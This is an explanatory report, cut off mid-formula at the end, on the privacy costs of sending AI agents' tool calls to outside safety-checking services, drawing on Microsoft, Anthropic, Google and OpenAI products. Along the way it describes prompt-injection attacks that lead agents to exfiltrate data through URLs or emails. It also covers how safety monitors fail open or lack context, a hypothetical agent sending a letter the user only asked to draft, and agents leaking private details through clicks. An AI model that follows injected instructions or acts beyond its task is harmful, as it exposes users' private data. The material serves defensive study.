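# Privacy costs of checking AI agents' actions with outside safety services

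## How an agent's action comes to be checked by an outside service

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, sending messages or running code. It proposes each action as a tool call, which consists of a tool's name ("send email") and its inputs (a recipient and a text). Agents make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so the companies that run agents often check a tool call before it goes ahead. Some use a checking service, a party outside the user's control that judges whether the action is safe. The service needs some information about the action to do this, and that information can reveal what the user is trying to do.

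Companies already sell such checks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controls for agents, describes venture-funded companies that record the tool calls of their customers' agents and step in when behaviour looks abnormal. The fleets they monitor reportedly run to thousands of agents.

The following example is used throughout. A user asks an agent to compare three clinics that offer a treatment the user would rather keep private, and to draft a letter asking the user's employer for time off. The agent searches the web, reads about prices and waiting times on the clinics' sites, and saves the letter as a draft in the user's mailbox. Nothing in the task is dangerous, but it takes perhaps a dozen tool calls, and each may trigger a check.

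### From the request to the verdict

The agent's software passes the user's request to a language model, which replies with a next step, such as opening the price list on the first clinic's site. At this point the step is only a proposal, and the software can still drop it.

The main reason to stop and check at this point is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page, email or document in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. Microsoft describes a finance agent that processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An outsider emails it what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's internal knowledge base and email out the results. The agent has permission to use every tool this requires, so ordinary access controls are unlikely to stop the attack. The clinic user faces a similar risk because a page that compares clinics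 could contain hidden text telling the agent to open an address with the user's details written into it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the whole URL that a visitor requests and commonly logs it. Opening the address would therefore be enough to send the details to the attacker, and the user would notice nothing.

The software therefore holds the call back and sends a description of it to the checking service. In the set-up Microsoft documents for Copilot Studio, its platform for building agents, this happens every time an agent is about to use a tool. The service replies "allow" or "block". If the call is blocked, the agent stops and notifies the user. Otherwise it carries on, and the user sees no sign of the check.

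Other designs have more than two outcomes. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents fail, the check can also return corrective feedback, and the agent tries again. If the agent runs out of retries, the check permanently blocks the call and forwards the complete history of the interaction to a human. When a web address appears likely to send information from the conversation to a third party, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

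If the outside service doesn't answer within one second, Copilot Studio by default lets the action proceed. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, page fetches by its coding agent, Claude Code, instead fail if the user's network blocks the connection to the company's blocklist, unless the user has switched the check off.

An approval also has to apply to one exact action, or an agent could get permission for a harmless call and then run a different one. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the user's side record the final call before the check and compare it with the call about to be released. Any change triggers a new check, and with it another disclosure to the service. They also point out that refusing an action does not undo the disclosure, since a service that blocks a letter has already received it.

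### The parties

Six parties can take part in a single check.

| Party | Role | Position in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task | Wants the comparison and the letter |
| Agent operator | Runs the agent's software and decides which checks to use | Holds the request and everything the agent fetches |
| Model provider | Runs the language model that proposes the actions | Reads the request, the clinics' pages and the letter |
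| Checking service | Answers whether an action is safe | Receives a question about a page or about the letter |
| Relay | Forwards questions so that the checking service does not see where they come from | Knows that this user asked something |
| Visited site | Serves the page | Sees the URL and the network address that requested it |

One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft runs Copilot Studio and also sells a checking service for it, though customers can choose another vendor or build their own. OpenAI supplies the agent, the model and the URL check. With Claude Code, different companies may handle the model and the check. If a customer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the check still goes to Anthropic.

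The relay, by contrast, is useful only if it is independent of the checking service. Google's URL checks in Chrome go through a relay run by a separate company, Fastly (Google, 2024). Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood warn in *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* that collusion between the parties can undo the separation.

These overlaps limit what a private check can achieve. If the checking service belongs to the model provider, disguising the question withholds very little, because the provider has already read the user's request. Luo and colleagues likewise address only the additional exposure that the check creates, and treat whatever the service gets through other channels as already known to it. They do allow for two services inside one company, provided that the company really isolates access between them. The clinic's web server receives the agent's request for the page regardless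 of the check.

### Lookups and judgments

Checks come in two kinds, and they differ greatly in how much the service needs to know.

In a lookup, the software checks whether one identifier is on a list. The identifier may be a full URL or only the hostname, the part of the URL that names the site. The list may contain known dangers or things known to be harmless. OpenAI's check uses the second kind of list. It looks for the exact URL in an index of public addresses found by a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations. A URL that is already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets.

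The choice of identifier affects how much a checking service can learn about the user. Claude Code sends only the hostname. OpenAI matches the whole address, arguing that trust in a domain is too coarse a test because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere. In the clinic user's case, the hostname tells the service that somebody is visiting a certain clinic, and the full URL may also reveal which treatment they are reading about.

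The second kind of check is a judgment by a remote classifier, a model that the checking service runs and that assesses an action from its content and context. Luo and colleagues write the input to such a judgment as

$$A_t = (u, a_t, h_{<t})$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, $a_t$ is the tool call awaiting execution at step $t$, and $h_{<t}$ is the history of earlier tool calls and what they returned. Their example is an office agent that may read internal price lists but has instructions to send a customer only the public version of a quotation. Nobody can tell whether a particular email breaks that rule without knowing the instructions, the recipient, the text and where the text came from.

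The letter to the employer raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agent proposes to send it, although the user asked only for a draft and may not want the treatment named in it. Checking the address, the tone or a list of dangerous recipients would not reveal the error, because the letter is polite and addressed to a real personnel office. To catch the error, a classifier needs the original request and the letter, which are the two most private things in the task.

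The context a check needs depends partly on what it is meant to catch. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists questions for a check before execution, including whether the inputs are well formed, whether the user intended the action and whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources. A program can answer the first from the call alone, but it needs the conversation and the earlier results to answer the other two. At least one commercial service analyses less than that. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that the security company's product receives the user's prompt and recent history but analyses only the tool name and its inputs. This would be enough to catch the sample case in Microsoft's guide for developers, where an agent told to email a customer blind-copies a suspicious outside address, but not to detect that the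 clinic user never asked for the letter to be sent.

### Why the check leaves the user's machine

Some checks don't need an outside service. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes a control that decides on each tool call without consulting a model, and argues that consulting one every time would add too much delay. In principle, a fixed rule like this can run alongside the agent and disclose nothing. Operators use outside services when they need something that a fixed rule or a stored list can't provide.

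A list of unsafe sites stored on a device can quickly go out of date. Google reports that most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes, while Chrome's local list updated every 30 to 60 minutes, so a phishing site could appear, harm users and disappear between updates. The full list also keeps growing, and some devices lack the storage to hold it or a connection good enough to keep it current.

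Services also pool what they learn about attacks. Luo and colleagues compare agent checks with the rest of computer security, where specialised providers already draw on threats seen across many customers and maintain their detection methods full time. An operator with a single agent would see few attacks and would have to learn from them on its own.

The last reason is secrecy, which does not apply to every list. An attacker who could read a service's detection rules could adjust an attack until it passed, so Luo and colleagues plan for an observer who tries to recover the rules from stored data. Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?*, a blog post on Google's system for warning browsers about dangerous sites, gives the example of a service that checks for stolen passwords and may not want to hand out its collection of them. According to the post, though, letting the client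 learn the contents of a list of dangerous URLs is not a problem. When a list does not need to be secret, the remaining reasons to use a service instead of keeping a copy on the user's machine are freshness and size.

### Four things that a check can expose

Privacy in this setting covers several different things, and a technique that protects one of them may do nothing for the rest.

An outside service can learn what the user's software asks, such as the address of a clinic's page or the text of a letter. It can also learn who is asking from an account name or the network (IP) address of the connection. Kühlewind and colleagues treat separating who someone is from what they do as a general principle for designing internet protocols. In Google's arrangement with Fastly, the relay receives the user's network address but cannot read the query, and Google can read the query but does not receive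 the address.

Even then, the service may be able to tell which queries are related, which is called linkability. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines the opposite, unlinkability, as an observer's inability to distinguish whether two items are related. A single query about one clinic could come from a patient, a supplier or a journalist. Queries about three clinics and one employer's website, sent minutes apart and visibly from the same source, have fewer plausible explanations. Linked queries can also identify the user. Educated Guesswork gives the hypothetical example of a server that receives, over one connection, visits to a person's code repository, the editing page of their own site and someone else's Instagram profile. The first two visits suggest who the user is, so the server can connect that person to the Instagram profile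 they viewed, even without seeing their address.

The fourth thing, the contents of the list, belongs to the service, not the user. It still matters to the user, because a service that will not release its list must receive a question in some form to check an action.

### Hashes, prefixes and k-anonymity

The simplest lookup sends the identifier unchanged. Google's *Overview of Web Risk*, which describes a URL-checking service for businesses, states the drawback: "the server knows which URLs you look up."

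A common first step away from this is hashing. A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, the function Google uses for these lists, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same URL always gives the same hash, two different URLs practically never share one, and nobody can feasibly compute the URL from the hash. But a hash still hides a URL badly, because most URLs aren't secret and the service can hash all the ones it knows and look for a match. Educated Guesswork notes that a server could identify most inputs this way if clients sent it full hashes.

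Truncation helps more, because the software cuts the hash to its first few bytes, the hash prefix, which many URLs share. In Google's *Using the Update API*, the prefixes are mostly 4 bytes long, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values. If the web held a trillion URLs, each prefix would match about 230 of them on average, and the service could not determine with certainty from the prefix alone which one the user meant.

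Those 230 URLs form an anonymity set. Cooper and colleagues define this as a set of people whom an observer cannot tell apart because they have the same attributes, but the idea also applies to URLs. A query has k-anonymity if at least k candidates match what the service has received.

The value of k depends on which candidates one counts. If the candidates are a hundred million bare hostnames, there is about a 98% chance that no other hostname shares a clinic's 4-byte prefix. The value of k also does not reflect how likely each candidate is. If one of 230 candidate URLs belongs to a popular site and the rest are pages that almost nobody opens, the service can make a good guess at which one is being checked.

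### How far to trust the other side

Any promise of privacy depends on an assumption about how the other party behaves. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) describes the two usual assumptions. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A semi-honest checking service would answer every question about the clinics correctly, but keep a log and study it afterwards. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. For example, a malicious service might put a harmless clinic on its list just to find out who asks about it. Educated Guesswork raises this possibility for a well-known social network.

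Luo and colleagues assume a semi-honest service. This assumption seems reasonable for an established company bound by contracts, but not if an intruder has taken over the company's servers.

Special hardware can reduce dependence on the company's conduct. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as an environment that provides some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the code that runs there. These parties can include the machine's operating system, its administrators and its owner. Many TEEs also support attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of its current state so that somebody else can verify it remotely. The clinic user's software could then confirm which classifier was running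 before sending the letter, and the classifier could read the letter without exposing it to the company's staff. This assurance depends on the absence of side channels, such as variations in power use or timing that let the machine's owner work out what is happening inside. Researchers have demonstrated side-channel attacks on certain TEEs.

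## What today's checks send to the checking service

The amount of data a check sends varies widely by product. Some checks send a single hostname. Others send the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the user's identity, and resend all of it each time the agent tries to use a tool.

### Hostnames and web addresses

Claude Code's WebFetch tool retrieves a web page and answers a question about it. It first checks only the page's hostname against a blocklist on Anthropic's server. According to Anthropic, the tool then reuses the result for that hostname for five minutes. If the clinic user's agent opened ten pages across the three clinics' sites within that time, and each clinic used a single hostname, Anthropic would receive three queries.

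Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, examined this traffic from the outside. The service replied with the hostname and a yes or no on whether the tool could fetch from it. If a page redirected to a different host, the tool did not follow, and the agent had to make a new call, which would trigger a check on the new hostname. Shilkov also got an answer to a request that included no login, so the blocklist evidently did not need an account name, though any server receives the network address a request comes from.

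The hostname check is on by default, even for most customers who use the model through another company's cloud, for whom Anthropic turns off error reporting and usage statistics by default. Claude Code's general setting for stopping non-essential traffic does not affect the check. Users must turn it off with a separate setting, `skipWebFetchPreflight`. The tool will then try to retrieve any address, so Anthropic suggests adding rules about which domains the agent may reach.

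Developers who build their own URL check can send much more. Google's Safe Browsing service has a method called urls.search that transmits complete URLs. Google lists "No URL Confidentiality" as its drawback and simplicity as its advantage, since the developer just sends a URL and gets back any threats associated with it. The alternative, hashes.search, sends only hash prefixes, but the developer's software has to put each URL into a standard form, generate variants of it and hash them. This extra work gives a developer in a hurry a good reason to choose urls.search. Google's sample requests also include the developer's access key, which identifies the customer to Google. Google says it uses network addresses only for essential networking and to defend against denial-of-service attacks.

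The amount of data sent can also depend on the circumstances. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, Chrome's standard protection normally sends an obscured part of a page's address through a relay. If something looks suspicious, such as a user entering a saved password on an uncommon site, Chrome may send the full address and pieces of the page directly to Google. Under the optional "enhanced protection", it sends addresses and pieces of pages whenever it lacks information about a site. Chrome is more likely to lack information about a small clinic's website than about a large hospital's.

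OpenAI's link check looks up the full address in an index of public URLs. OpenAI claims only that this stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or hidden instructions.

Google applies a similar rule to the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a fixed check allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. In both products, the check protects the user's privacy against the sites that the agent visits. It also makes legitimate private links less convenient to use, such as a personal booking link emailed by a clinic, which no public index should contain.

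### Checks that leave out the web page

Chrome's agent, which Google calls auto browse, also checks whole actions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, without any unfiltered web content. Parker explains that this prevents hidden instructions on a web page from directly influencing the critic. Google Cloud has since described the critic as one of the main protections in auto browse.

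This design would also suit a user who wanted to disclose less, but Chrome's other safeguards cancel most of the benefit. Another classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. The agent also needs Google's models to work, and TechSpot reports that Chrome streams all of the agent's page interactions to Google's servers.

As another safeguard, Chrome's agent would probably ask the clinic user for confirmation, because it does so before opening certain sensitive sites, including ones that deal with personal medical information. It identifies these sites from a list. The task would also leave records. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says users can find their chats in their Gemini activity and the sites the agent visited in their Chrome history.

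Claude Code has a comparable check, called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would be the default for several paid plans. In recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor normally start in auto mode, whichever cloud supplies the model. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, which would take such reviews well beyond programmers.

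When Claude Code sends a request to the classifier itself, the request contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple reads and searches, and a file of standing instructions for the project. It leaves out what the tools returned. Anthropic, like Google, says this prevents hostile text in a file or web page from manipulating the classifier directly. In the clinic task, the classifier would receive the user's request and the letter, but not the clinics' pages. Here too, a separate program on the server scans incoming tool results, including those pages, for prompt injection.

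Leaving out tool results makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose an agent wants to upload code to a repository, and the classifier's decision depends on whether the repository is public. The agent may have run a command that shows this, but Anthropic notes that the classifier does not receive the command's output. The user has to provide the answer in a message or in the settings.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that context helps. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding tasks. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, across attacks Anthropic had studied and others it had never had access to.

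A classifier with a restricted view can still be useful. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to judge without context, so the result is only weak evidence of how well auto mode would judge an action like sending the clinic user's letter, which looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the original request.

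### Sending the conversation

Copilot Studio sends far more through its external threat detection, which Microsoft still labels a preview in its documentation. Microsoft publishes the request format for security companies that want to receive these requests. The table applies that format to the clinic example, when the agent is about to save the letter as a draft.

| Part of the request | Required by the format | Contents in the clinic example |
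|---|---|---|
| User's message | Yes | The request to compare clinics and draft a letter |
| Agent's reasoning | No | Why the agent chose to save a draft |
| Recent chat | No | Any follow-up questions about the treatment or dates |
| Earlier tool outputs | No | Prices and waiting times from the clinics' sites |
| Tool definition | Yes | The name and description of the tool that saves drafts |
| Tool inputs | Yes | The recipient and the full text of the letter |
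| Agent and conversation identifiers | Yes | Codes that recur in every check on the conversation |
| User identifier | No | The user's ID in the organisation's directory |

The customer can't choose which of these parts to send, even though the format marks half of them as optional. Microsoft states that the data sharing is "not customizable" and advises organisations to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable with that. An administrator can select a different provider for each group of agents, or disconnect the service. Microsoft also warns that the provider's data policies may differ from Microsoft's and that the provider may store the data in another region.

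A checking service may need only a small part of the data it receives to make a decision. In Microsoft's sample request, the email with a suspicious blind-copy address, the service can find that address from the tool inputs alone. The request also contains three chat messages with their timestamps, the customer's email address from an earlier lookup, a note that the user wants to notify the customer, and identifiers for the user, the conversation and the current step of the plan.

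The conversation identifier lets a Copilot Studio provider link its records by conversation, whereas a service that receives only URLs has to work out which ones belong to the same task. The provider also receives the user's message with each check. If the clinic task takes a dozen tool calls, the provider gets up to a dozen copies of the request, along with a growing collection of results from the clinics' sites.

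CrowdStrike analyses only the tool name and inputs because, it explains, the user has already submitted the prompt to the model by the time the check takes place. Yet it also states that its product logs the latest user message and the conversation history, which play no part in the verdict, along with the tool inputs.

The customer can limit this by logging only metadata. At the other extreme, the "No Policy, Log Only" setting records the agent's activity without applying any detection rules. An organisation that chose it would accept the full disclosure and get a record, but no protection while the agent acts.

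The organisation that runs the agent makes these choices, and its interests may differ from the user's. Suppose the clinic user's employer had supplied the agent. With content logging on, the employer's security staff could see the request to compare clinics in CrowdStrike's console. The user might have left the treatment out of the letter to keep the employer from finding out about it.

### What the service learns that it didn't already know

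The volume of data is a poor guide to the privacy cost of a check, because the recipient may already hold the same data. Luo and colleagues call the relevant quantity audit-induced privacy exposure, or added exposure for short. It is what the checking service learns from the check beyond what it already had. A standard measure from information theory expresses the idea:

$$I(X; Q \mid K)$$

Here $X$ stands for the private facts of the task, $Q$ for everything the service receives through its checks, and $K$ for what it already knows. The expression measures how much $Q$ reduces the remaining uncertainty about $X$ for somebody who knows $K$. If $K$ already contains everything in $Q$, the added exposure is zero, however long the message is. The same message can therefore reveal much more to one recipient than to another.

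When the checker is also the model provider, the check adds almost no exposure because the provider has already read the user's request. This applies to Claude Code on Anthropic's own service and to OpenAI's link check. In Chrome, a relay keeps Google from linking people's IP addresses to the pages they open themselves, but when they let the agent browse, Google receives the pages it opens anyway.

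Even when the company that provides the agent platform also runs the check, the check can create an extra record. Microsoft's security product, Defender, can check agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that this arrangement also logs the agents' outbound tool calls in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. Microsoft learns nothing new about the task, but the log is a second copy that different people may be able to read.

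**The checker is a third party.** A company such as CrowdStrike has no other role in the conversation, so nearly everything in the request is new to it. The check requires only some of this data. CrowdStrike could apply the same rules if it received only the tool name and inputs. When the agent opens a clinic's price list, this would reduce the request to little more than a URL. The benefit would be smaller when the agent saves the letter, because the letter's text is a tool input. CrowdStrike would no longer receive the chat, the clinics' prices or the user's identity, but it would still receive one of the two most private items in the task.

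URL checks can involve a third party too. If an agent runs on another company's model and its operator uses urls.search, Google receives a list of full URLs that it would not otherwise have got from the agent. Google also receives the network address of the machine that sends the queries, which is either the operator's server, if it makes them for all users, or the user's own computer, if software there makes them.

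**The model can run on one company's cloud while the check goes to the model's maker.** When somebody uses Claude Code through Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the prompts go to the cloud provider. But Anthropic states that WebFetch still contacts Anthropic's server to check the hostname. Without this check, Anthropic would not learn that the user's agent was visiting a certain clinic's website. The customer may well have chosen the cloud provider to keep such information from other companies.

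Whether this applies depends on which company runs the model, and the cloud's name doesn't always show that. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* describes Google's platform as operated by Google but Microsoft's, called Foundry, as operated by Anthropic. Claude Platform on AWS, which customers buy through Amazon's marketplace, also calls Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic runs the model on these last two services, so the hostname adds almost nothing to what it already receives.

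Auto mode's review uses the user's messages and commands, which reveal far more than a hostname, but the server reviews them as part of the requests that the session already sends to the model. *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates this change to 19 September 2026 and lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places where it applies. For a customer on Google Cloud, reviewing whole actions therefore requires no separate connection to Anthropic, while the much smaller hostname check does.

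Exposure also depends on how long a service keeps the data. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days for standard commercial accounts and individual subscribers, or five years for individual subscribers who let the company use their data to improve its models. Some organisations can arrange for no retention. The policy lists these periods by type of Anthropic account and sets none specifically for hostnames. Someone who reaches the model through Google may have no such account, so it is unclear how long Anthropic keeps the clinics' hostnames.

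### When no verdict arrives

A check can also return no answer because the service is slow or the network blocks the request. The software then either lets the action through (failing open) or stops it (failing closed).

Microsoft tells security companies that Copilot Studio allows an action if their reply takes more than one second. That is the default, but Microsoft's instructions for administrators include a setting that blocks the action instead. CrowdStrike confirms that the administrator's choice also applies when its own product takes too long.

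Failing open keeps agents working during an outage, but users can lose privacy without getting a safety check in return. By the time the one-second limit runs out, Copilot Studio has normally sent the message, the chat and the tool inputs. The provider may have received and logged all of it, even though the action goes ahead without a verdict.

WebFetch won't fetch a page if it can't complete its check, so a company that blocks traffic to Anthropic's server to keep hostnames private also loses page fetches. Anthropic offers two ways to restore them, but no setting keeps the blocklist and hides the hostnames. The company can let the traffic through and disclose the hostnames, or it can turn the check off and lose the blocklist.

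In auto mode, if the server doesn't review a session at all, for example because a company's internal gateway removes the request for review, Claude Code goes back to sending its own requests to a classifier. If the server reviews the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action. According to Anthropic, it can also stop working on the user's request after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

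These rules affect any attempt to make checks more private, because hiding a question usually adds time for extra computation or an extra network step. On Copilot Studio's default setting, every action would go through if a private check needed more than a second.

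## What a record of checks shows about the user's purpose

A checking service that keeps the queries it receives builds up a record of what an agent set out to do. Someone who reads the record can try to infer which page or action each query was about, who the user is, and what the user is trying to achieve. These inferences need different evidence, so a service might know exactly which page an agent opened but not who asked for it, or guess why the user wanted a page without ever learning which page it was.

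### What the clinic user's record gives away

Suppose the service receives only hostnames, as Anthropic does from Claude Code's page-fetching tool. The clinic task would leave three clinics' hostnames in the record, a few minutes apart. If the agent also looked up the employer's leave policy, the employer's hostname would follow. The record would contain no prices and none of the letter's text. But somebody who looks at three clinics of the same kind is probably choosing where to have treatment, and if the clinics specialise, their names may show which treatment. The employer's hostname would suggest that the user works there and may need time off.

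More detailed queries make each inference easier:

| The service receives | Page or action | Person | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostnames | Three clinics, but no particular page | Little, unless an account name or network address comes with them | Probably choosing a clinic |
| Full URLs | The price list for one treatment | The same, unless an address contains personal details | Comparing prices for that treatment |
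| Tool inputs | A draft letter to the employer | The name at the end of the letter | Taking time off, and perhaps the reason |

A blocked letter appears in the record as fully as an allowed one, because blocking an action does not undo its disclosure. Websites and internet providers would not learn about a blocked proposal, since they see only the requests that go out. If hidden text on a web page caused the agent to propose sending the letter, someone reading the record could wrongly conclude that the user had wanted to send it.

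The published evidence on these inferences is mostly indirect, because researchers have studied web trackers, the websites that agents visit and people watching a network rather than services that check agents. A service that looks up hostnames or URLs records a sequence of destinations, as trackers and network watchers do, so findings based on that sequence should largely apply to it. Findings based on page content or on clicks within a site should apply only if the service receives those too.

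### Recognising the user

Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, analysed a month of browsing by 2,148 people in Germany, covering about 9.2 million visits to almost 50,000 domains. For 95% of the people, nobody else in the data had the same four most-visited domains, in any order. When the researchers kept only visits to the 100 most popular domains, a person's five most-visited domains were still unique for 82%.

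These figures measure how much people differ from one another during one period, not whether an observer could name anybody or recognise the same person later. To test recognition, Oliveira and colleagues compared each person's lists from two consecutive periods, using ten hours of browsing data. The lists matched for 60% of people when they contained five domains, 80% with ten and 90% with fifteen. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported 90% as their main result, using lists of twenty domains.

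The recognition figures deserve less weight than the 95%. Two lists count as a match only if they are identical. Longer lists have more places to differ, so it is odd that they did better. The researchers also make no claim about whether the lists stay stable beyond adjacent periods.

*Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) used data much closer to a checking service's record. A Japanese security company's protective browser toolbar logged the URLs its customers visited, with their consent. About 150,000 people used it each day over two years. The researchers cut the URLs down to domains and trained a model on each user's past browsing. They then gave the model a later day's browsing without the user's identifier and had it rank the most likely users. In a pool of 150,000, the right user was among the top ten in over 55% of cases. Identifying the exact user was harder,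 and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, levelled off at around 0.4.

Most agent tasks produce far fewer requests than a day's browsing, but Crichton and colleagues also tested the model on only the first five requests of a day, which people typically make within a minute. With these, the model ruled out 78–85% of the other users on average. In a pool of 25,000, an 85% reduction would still leave 3,750 candidates, so five requests usually don't identify the user.

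The methods in both studies identify people by their habits, and an agent's task may include few of them. The clinic user has probably never visited these clinics' websites before, so the hostnames wouldn't match anything in an older record. The employer's website could be a better clue, particularly if the employer is small, because Crichton and colleagues found that regular visits to niche sites made people easier to identify. A service that receives a user identifier, as Copilot Studio's providers can, doesn't need to compare habits to recognise the user.

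Text can identify people even without a record of their habits. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how Google must anonymise search data before sharing it with competing search engines, which includes removing user identifiers and many rare terms. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined six months of data from Ireland that Google had treated this way. About 18% of the queries were still unique, and about 44% of the records were unique when location, language, device type and day were included. Some people had searched for their own names or asked for directions from their homes, and the researchers re-identified several individuals. A checking service would receive text like this in tool inputs, and often in search URLs, but not in hostnames.

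### Recovering the purpose from a list of sites

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about purpose. It studies research agents, which answer a question by searching the web and reading many pages. If such an agent runs on the user's own computer, the internet provider can see which domains it contacts and the order, timing and size of the transfers, but not full URLs, page contents or the user's prompt.

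The researchers gave a language model five lists of domains, each paired with the prompt that had produced it. They then gave it a new list and asked it to guess the prompt. Another model scored how similar each guess was to the real prompt, from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for 20 test prompts run through GPT Researcher, an agent that contacted about 70 domains per prompt.

| What the observer saw | Same goal | Same type of source | Same subject |
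|---|---|---|---|
| Full URLs | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 |
| All domains (about 70) | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| 20% of domains (about 14) | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 |
| 10% of domains (about 7) | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 5% of domains (3 or 4) | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.335 |
| 2% of domains (1 or 2) | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |

Jeong and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts. That figure is an average similarity score, not the share of prompts the model recovered. The guesses captured the kind of task better than its subject. An observer might learn that a user was comparing medical treatments but get the treatment wrong. One or two domains were enough for a goal score of 0.345, so 0.770 is less impressive than it would be if a nearly uninformed guess scored zero.

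The test was small, and the goal score varied. It fell to 0.585 on a different set of prompts. With the original prompts, it was 0.565 for an agent built with AutoGen and 0.540 for one called Browser-Use.

Although the study is about internet providers, its main data resemble what a checking service would receive. The researchers took GPT Researcher's domains from the agent's own log of the pages it visited. A real provider would have to filter out traffic to advertisers and trackers, while a service that checks each hostname before a page loads would get a clean list. The list wouldn't need to be complete, because the scores hardly changed when the observer saw only 60% of the domains. Software that skips some checks, for example by reusing recent answers, may therefore do little to hide the purpose of a long task. Adding the time of each visit didn't consistently improve the scores.

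Decoys helped somewhat. When the agent ran one decoy prompt on a related topic alongside each real one, the goal score fell from 0.770 to 0.610, and with five decoys it fell to 0.565. Each decoy takes extra time and computing power, and with a checking service it would also need its own checks.

Jeong and colleagues also tested what an observer could learn over a longer period. They invented users with 32 traits each, such as age, job and political views, and simulated a week of prompts that hinted at five of those traits. From the domains alone, a model typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and up to 19 for some users. Health insurance and veteran status scored highest. If the invented users resemble the American population, most have insurance and few are veterans, so a model could do well on both by guessing the more common answer.

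An observer who cannot see the destinations may still learn about the user from the pattern of encrypted traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could recognise which agents somebody uses and, over time, infer personal attributes from that use. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends the testing of such attacks to groups of agents working together, but cautions that the attacks may not work as well on real networks as in the laboratory.

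### What an agent's choices reveal

A website can record what an agent does there, including what it types and clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, using two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in total. Each prompt mixed details the task needed with unnecessary ones. In one example, a user wants glucose test strips and also mentions a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking a product for divorce parties.

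Agents revealed more through their behaviour than through what they typed. With GPT-4o and Browser-Use on Amazon, the researchers counted 905 actions, such as clicks, that directly disclosed an unnecessary detail, compared with 182 disclosures in typed text. Some of the details were harmless, such as a preference for Bluetooth. The evaluator also knew in advance which details to look for, so the counts measure how often agents disclosed them, not how often a website would notice.

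A service that checks only hostnames would not receive most of these disclosures, since every page on Amazon's shop has the same hostname. A service that checks full URLs would also receive any search terms and filters in the address, and the search terms can be very revealing. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that in a September 2025 test, Perplexity's Comet browser copied users' conversation histories into the search boxes of other companies' sites. A checking service could receive parts of a conversation this way, even though it was never meant to.

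In a small test with 13 invented users, telling the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosure from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing unnecessary details before the agent started worked better, and increased the share of tasks it completed by up to 17.9 percentage points. This should also keep those details from a checking service, because an agent can't put details it never received into a tool call.

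An agent can also pick up private facts during a task and reveal them on another site. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, had agents read a private fact on one site and then complete a task on a second site. One agent reads that the user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for an event. It can register through the union or choose "Continue without an organization". Both options complete the registration, but the first reveals the membership. The researchers' condition for this kind of leakage is equivalent to

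$$I(S; O \mid V) > 0$$

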